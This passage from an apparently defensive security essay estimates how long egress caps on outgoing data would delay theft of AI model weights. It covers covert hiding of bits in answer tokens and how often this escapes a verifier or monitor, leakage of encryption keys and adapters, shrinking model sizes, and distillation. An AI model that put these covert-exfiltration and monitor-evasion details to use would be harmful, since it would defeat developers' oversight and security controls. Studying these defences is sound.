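A site that sends out 1 TB of plain text a day produces about 250 billion tokens, at roughly 4 bytes per token. The theft would take almost three years and use every answer the site produced. Compressing the weights 14-fold first would shorten the theft to about 11 weeks. The table compares this with other rates from the experiments.

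| Hidden bits per token | Where the rate comes from | 1 TB file | Compressed 14-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.286 | Most the verifier allows on Qwen3-30B-A3B if the attacker chooses the requests | 112 days | 8 days |
| 0.119 | Most it allows on the same model with ordinary requests | 269 days | 19 days |
| 0.03 | Unnoticed on the same model in 250 answers | 2.9 years | 11 weeks |
| 0.01 | Usually unnoticed on Qwen3-32B in 250 answers | 8.8 years | 7.5 months |

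The times in the table depend on the number of tokens sent, not the number of bytes. At 2 bytes per token, as earlier sections assumed, 1 TB would contain twice as many tokens, and every time would be half as long. Compressing answers with a small language model would not slow this kind of theft, because the customer would still receive the same tokens and anything hidden in them. Shorter answers would slow it, because they contain fewer tokens.

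Some of the assumptions favor the thief. The 14-fold compression starts from 16 bits per parameter. Kimi K3's published file already uses fewer, so compressing it to the same 1.15 bits would shorten the theft only from 4.6 years to 14 months. The estimates also assume that the thief receives all of the site's output. Someone whose accounts received a tenth of it would need ten times as long, or about two years for the 1 TB file even after 14-fold compression. Few customers could use a tenth of the output without attracting attention.

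It is also far from certain that the leak would stay hidden for so long. At the experiment's average answer length, 2.7 × 10¹⁴ tokens amount to almost a trillion answers, whereas the monitor was given only 250. A developer who checked one answer in 10,000 would examine nearly 100 million during the theft. That sample would probably reveal a small but steady excess of mismatches, unless the thief matched the harmless pattern very closely.

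Small secrets could still leak quickly. At 0.03 bits per token, a typical 256-bit encryption key could leak in about 8,500 tokens, or roughly 30 answers. At the same rate, a 10 MB adapter would take about 15 minutes of the whole site's output. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues acknowledge that inference verification cannot prevent such leaks.

Developers keep encrypted backups of the weights, and Rinberg and colleagues warn that a thief who has already copied a backup needs only the key to read it. The thief then has to get 32 bytes out of the data center instead of a terabyte, and no practical cap or monitor on outgoing data would stop that in time. The developer therefore has to keep the keys in separate hardware that the inference servers cannot read, and guard the backups as carefully as the original weights.

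## Whether the models worth stealing will stay large

An encryption key is too small for a cap to protect, and a model could become too small as well. Developers need fewer parameters each year to reach a given level of ability, but they also keep building larger models to get beyond it. A rival who wants the best model will probably still have to steal a terabyte or more. For a thief who wants only one dangerous ability, such as hacking, the file needed may get smaller every few months.

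### Greenblatt's second thoughts

Greenblatt later wrote that his upload-limit proposal looked "somewhat less compelling" because developers, particularly OpenAI, had turned to smaller models that reason at length before answering. OpenAI's o1-mini produced 220 tokens a second, which suggested a small model. He guessed, with very low confidence, that it had about 100 billion parameters in total. At 4 bits each, they would fill a 50 GB file. An upload cap of 52 GB a day, under which stealing Kimi K3 would take 30 days, would let a thief copy that file out within a day.

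He added, as a partial reply, that users don't need to receive the reasoning, so the text that has to leave is much shorter than what the model writes. If the hidden reasoning is counted, o1 and o3 probably used more computation per token sent to a user than the original GPT-4 did.

The reply accounts for the amount of output but not the size of the file. Suppose a developer switches to a model with a tenth of the parameters that writes ten times as many tokens per request, with all the extra tokens hidden. The same chips can serve about as many customers as before, and those customers receive about as much text. The cap can stay the same, but a thief needs only a tenth of the time to steal the weights.

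### Fewer parameters for the same ability

Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, tried to measure how fast models are shrinking for a given level of ability. They define

capability density = effective parameters ÷ actual parameters

A model's effective size is the number of parameters a standard reference model would need to get the same test scores. To estimate it, the researchers trained six small reference models, with 5 million to 0.8 billion parameters, and fitted a curve for how prediction error falls as a model grows. A second curve, which also drew on larger open models, converted prediction error into test scores. Working backward from a test score through both curves gives the effective size. Density is the effective size divided by the actual size, so a 7-billion-parameter model that scores like a 14-billion-parameter reference model has a density of 2.

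Among 29 open models, the highest density doubled about every 3.3 months. Tsinghua University's *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"*, a notice about the same team's work, gives 3.5 months for the period from February 2023 to April 2025. If that continued,

parameters needed after t months = parameters needed now × 2^(−t ÷ 3.5)

The table applies this to a model with Kimi K3's abilities, stored at the same number of bits per parameter.

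| Months from now | Parameters needed | File size | Time to leave at 52 GB a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.8 trillion | 1.56 TB | 30 days |
| 6 | 850 billion | 475 GB | 9 days |
| 12 | 260 billion | 145 GB | 2.8 days |
| 24 | 24 billion | 13 GB | 6 hours |

The later rows are probably too pessimistic for the defender. The trend comes from five public tests, and developers can prepare their models for those. The calculation also assumes a reference model trained on 1 trillion tokens, so a small model trained on far more text counts as dense even if nobody has found a better training method. The benefit of adding more text eventually runs out.

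But individual releases do show large drops in size. In April 2026 the Chinese company Alibaba released Qwen3.6-27B, a model with 27 billion parameters that Alibaba Cloud says beats the company's previous open flagship, which has 397 billion, on all major coding tests. The Decoder's *Qwen3.6-27B beats much larger predecessor on most coding benchmarks* reports scores of 77.2 against 76.2 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, and 59.3 against 52.5 on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work. Willison (2026), in *Qwen3.6-27B*, lists the old flagship at 807 GB and the new model at 55.6 GB, and he ran a 16.8 GB quantized version on his own computer. Under the 52 GB daily cap, copying these out would take about 16 days, 26 hours and 8 hours respectively.

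Part of this reduction comes from a change of design. The old flagship is a mixture of experts that uses 17 billion of its parameters for each token, while the new model uses all 27 billion. The new model therefore stores much less but does more computation per token. The scores also cover only coding, which Alibaba had focused on.

The research group Epoch AI found a similar pattern across many models in 2025. Models that ran on a single gaming chip costing under $2,500 matched the best models of 6 to 12 months earlier. Epoch AI cautions that developers of small open models are more likely to tune them for particular tests, so the real lag may be somewhat longer. The chip in its example, Nvidia's RTX 5090, has 32 GB of memory, and a thief could send out a file that size in 15 hours under the 52 GB cap. In a talk summarized by AI Engineer (2026), Ahmad Osman predicted that a model as capable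 as GLM-5.2, one of the largest open models, would run on the same chip by late 2027. This is one engineer's forecast, but it implies slower progress than Epoch AI measured.

### Facts take up as much room as before

Li found that rare facts are an exception. If scores on the 1,400 factual questions had followed the densing law, models of a fixed size would have gained about 15 percentage points a year. Across 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, the gain was about 1.6 points a year, statistically indistinguishable from zero.

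In *sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, Benjamin and Lawrence reran Li's analysis of an earlier version of the data. They criticized much of the work but confirmed this result, which held when they allowed for differences between developers and model families and when they changed the scoring. They point out that it doesn't refute the densing law in general, since Xiao and colleagues were measuring other abilities. They also call the densing-law paper "very suspect", without giving their reasons.

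How long size protects a model from theft depends on which kind of ability makes the model dangerous. Finding flaws in software depends heavily on reasoning. Advice on a rare pathogen or an obscure industrial control system may depend more on facts that a small model has no room for. Looking those facts up elsewhere works only if somebody has published them. Size therefore seems likely to protect broad expert knowledge for longer than it protects skill at coding or hacking.

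### Flagships have grown again

Greenblatt wrote his note during a period of smaller models, and the largest have since grown. Elon Musk often discloses the parameter counts of his company's Grok models, so their sizes are unusually easy to track. Grok 3 and Grok 4 had 3 trillion parameters, and in November 2025 Musk announced 6 trillion for Grok 5 (新智元, *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？*, 2026). By June 2026 the model in service apparently had only about 0.5 trillion, since Tech Times' *Musk's Big AI Week* (2026) reports that a newly trained model with 1.5 trillion was about three times as large. The new model became the basis for Grok 4.5. In July Musk said that Grok 4.6 would have 2 trillion (IT之家, *马斯克：Grok 4.6训练进入最后阶段*, 2026).

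| Model | Parameters | File at 4 bits | Time to leave at 52 GB a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 and Grok 4 | 3 trillion | 1.5 TB | 29 days |
| In service, June 2026 | about 0.5 trillion | 0.25 TB | 5 days |
| Grok 4.5 | 1.5 trillion | 0.75 TB | 14 days |
| Grok 4.6 | 2 trillion | 1 TB | 19 days |
| In training, April 2026 | 6 trillion and 10 trillion | 3 TB and 5 TB | 58 and 96 days |

Musk has not said which of the two largest models will become Grok 5, and neither had come out by early December. By June 2026, a developer who had set a cap for Grok 4 would have had a sixth of the expected delay. A 6-trillion-parameter replacement would have made the cap much safer again.

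Chinese developers have also built larger models. Moonshot went from 1 trillion parameters in Kimi K2.5 to 2.8 trillion in Kimi K3, and DeepSeek went from 671 billion to 1.6 trillion in V4 Pro. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 has 3.5 trillion, according to 钛媒体's *10万亿参数大模型，注定要被关进笼子里*. That is almost nine times as many as the open flagship that the 27-billion-parameter model beat. The same article repeats a rumor that GPT-6 has 10 trillion, but it wrongly attributes Anthropic's Mythos 5 to OpenAI, so its figures for closed models deserve little weight.

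Mixture-of-experts designs help explain how developers can keep increasing model size, because these models use only some of their parameters on each token. Kimi K3, for example, stores 27 parameters for each one it uses on a given token. Musk expected Grok 4.6 to run almost as fast as Grok 4.5 despite being a third larger. A mixture-of-experts model's total size also predicted its score on Li's questions better than its number of active parameters did. Developers thus have a reason to keep files large even while they try to reduce the computation each answer requires.

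Attempts to infer the size of other closed models are too uncertain to show a trend. Li estimated GPT-5.5's size from its answers to factual questions, and the first version of the paper gave 9.7 trillion parameters. Benjamin and Lawrence found that about 9% of the questions were ambiguous or had wrong answers, and that the code raised negative scores to zero although the paper said it did not. After they corrected both problems, the estimate fell to 1.5 trillion. Li's revised figure is 4.7 trillion, with a range of 1.5 to 15.1 trillion. At 4 bits per parameter, transferring a model in that range out would take 14 to 145 days under the 52 GB cap.

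A drop in these estimates doesn't necessarily mean that a model got smaller. The estimates for Anthropic's Opus models fall from about 1.3 trillion parameters for version 4.6 to 236 billion for version 4.8, which Li attributes to the later versions refusing to answer more often.

On the same questions, Anthropic's small model Haiku 4.5 scored 47%, and its large contemporary Opus 4.5 scored 71%. In open models, a gap that wide corresponds to roughly a 30-fold difference in parameters, though part of this gap may come from Haiku refusing more often. On the second-hardest of seven levels, GPT-5.5 scored 67%, while DeepSeek V4 Pro, the largest open model Li used for calibration, scored 17% without extended reasoning and 46% with it. Whoever holds a stolen file can therefore make it more useful by spending more on computing, even though the file stays the same size.

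### Distilled copies

A thief might get around the flagship's size through distillation, which means training a smaller "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher". An intruder who controlled the data center could in principle train a student there and send out only its weights. Sending out a student the size of Qwen3.6-27B would take 26 hours, compared with 30 days for Kimi K3.

Greenblatt thought such training would be hard to hide and little better than training a model elsewhere. He added that only some of a data center's processors may be connected in a way that suits training. The company's own training code would help, but an intruder who can reach that code can probably steal it and use it elsewhere. The remaining advantages are free computing time and the efficiency of learning from a better model.

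A rough calculation supports him. Xiao and colleagues use a standard approximation for the work of training:

operations = 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a student with 27 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens takes 1.6 × 10²³ operations. Processing the same text with a teacher that has Kimi K3's 104 billion active parameters takes another 2.1 × 10²³, at about two operations per parameter per token. If each processor performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, the total is about 10,700 processor-days. That would have occupied every chip in DeepSeek's February 2025 service for about six days, leaving customers without answers. An intruder using a tenth of the chips would need two months, twice as long as sending out the flagship itself under the 52 GB cap.

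Less ambitious distillation takes far fewer resources. In January 2025, DeepSeek trained several existing open models on about 800,000 examples, most of them generated by its reasoning model R1. But an intruder who needs only the teacher model's answers has little reason to train the student model inside the data center, and may not need to break in at all, because customers can collect answers too. Limits based on the size of the weights don't prevent this kind of imitation.

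DeepSeek's results also suggest what a student loses. Its 32-billion-parameter student, with about a twentieth of R1's parameters, scored 72.6 on a mathematics competition, compared with R1's 79.8, and 62.1 on the science questions of GPQA Diamond, compared with 71.5. The loss of factual knowledge is probably larger. Among the open models Li tested, a tenfold reduction in parameters lowered the overall score by about 16 points. The drop was 7 points on the easiest of the seven levels and 30 on the fourth.

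Xiao and colleagues found that distilled and pruned models usually have a lower capability density than the models they came from (pruning removes parameters that seem unimportant). A thief who wants a small model would then do better to steal one that its developer trained well at that size. Brundage also thinks people sometimes overstate what distillation can achieve. He had not seen conclusive evidence that DeepSeek partly distilled R1 from OpenAI's o1, and even if it had, R1 trailed OpenAI's best models on various tests. He expects some attackers will still want the original weights.

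### When only an adapter is private

A company that customizes an open model with an adapter has a much smaller file to protect, because the adapter stores only a correction to the weights. A 4,096-by-4,096 weight matrix contains 16.8 million numbers. A typical adapter represents the correction as the product of a 4,096-by-16 matrix and a 16-by-4,096 matrix, which together contain 131,072 numbers, or 128 times fewer.

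The thief can download the rest of the model legally and needs to steal only the adapter, which would take at most about 7 hours on Rinberg's figures. To make stealing even a 200 MB adapter, the largest in Rinberg's range, take 30 days, a small team would have to limit its outgoing data to 6.7 MB a day, about 1% of what it normally sends.

A small adapter can't hold the general abilities of a frontier model, but it can specialize a capable public model for confidential work. As public models improve, this combination could become more valuable. An adapter for a closed model is almost useless to a thief who doesn't also have the model, so adapter theft mainly threatens companies that build on open weights.

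### The cap and the flagship's smaller siblings

Developers usually offer models of several sizes, and a cap based on the largest protects the others much less. Suppose a site holds one model the size of Kimi K3 and another the size of Qwen3.6-27B. Under the 52 GB daily cap, stealing the larger model would take 30 days and stealing the smaller about one. To make the smaller model take 30 days too, the developer would have to lower the cap to 1.9 GB a day, little more than the text that one of DeepSeek's servers produced in a day.

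Small models also tend to handle most of the traffic because they are cheap to run, so the sibling needs a higher cap even though its file is smaller. Greenblatt was unsure how important it was to protect such models. If the sibling can't do anything dangerous and its theft would cost only money, a developer may reasonably accept the risk.

That judgment can quickly become outdated. If a flagship model acquires a dangerous ability this year and small models lag by the 6 to 12 months that Epoch AI measured, the developer's small model may have the ability next year. The developer then has to protect a second, much smaller file, for which a cap on outgoing data is far less useful. A developer that tests only its flagship for dangerous abilities would miss this change.

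By then, open models may make the small file less important to protect. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models of early 2026 trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind in December. If those gaps persist, anyone can download a large model with a given ability before a small one has it, so a thief gains little by stealing the small one. The danger is greater if developers or governments stop the open release of models with dangerous abilities. A closed developer's small model could then be the easiest place to get such an ability, and its file size would hardly slow a thief.

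Brundage replies that some weights will always be worth protecting, either because they cost billions of dollars to train or because they contain sensitive data. That is probably right, but a model trained on sensitive data need not be large. The egress cap works best for large, expensive models, so a small model with sensitive data needs the kind of secure storage used for private keys.

### A critical mass that doesn't shrink

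The AI models worth stealing may get smaller, but physics fixes the minimum mass of plutonium that can sustain a chain reaction for a given material and design. The reaction continues only if each fission causes, on average, at least one more before the neutrons escape. Smaller lumps lose a larger share of their neutrons through the surface, and below the critical mass they lose too many to keep the reaction going. A more skilled designer can use less material, so official thresholds leave a margin, but no discovery changes how plutonium behaves. The IAEA has used a threshold of 8 kg of plutonium since the 1970s.

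If the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb had followed the densing law, it would have fallen from 8 kg to about 740 grams after one year and 69 grams after two, little more than the uranium Smirnov put in each vial. The IAEA would have had to rewrite its inspection rules several times a year. A developer who relies on file size has roughly the same problem with any fixed dangerous ability, and has to recalculate the cap whenever a smaller model has that ability.
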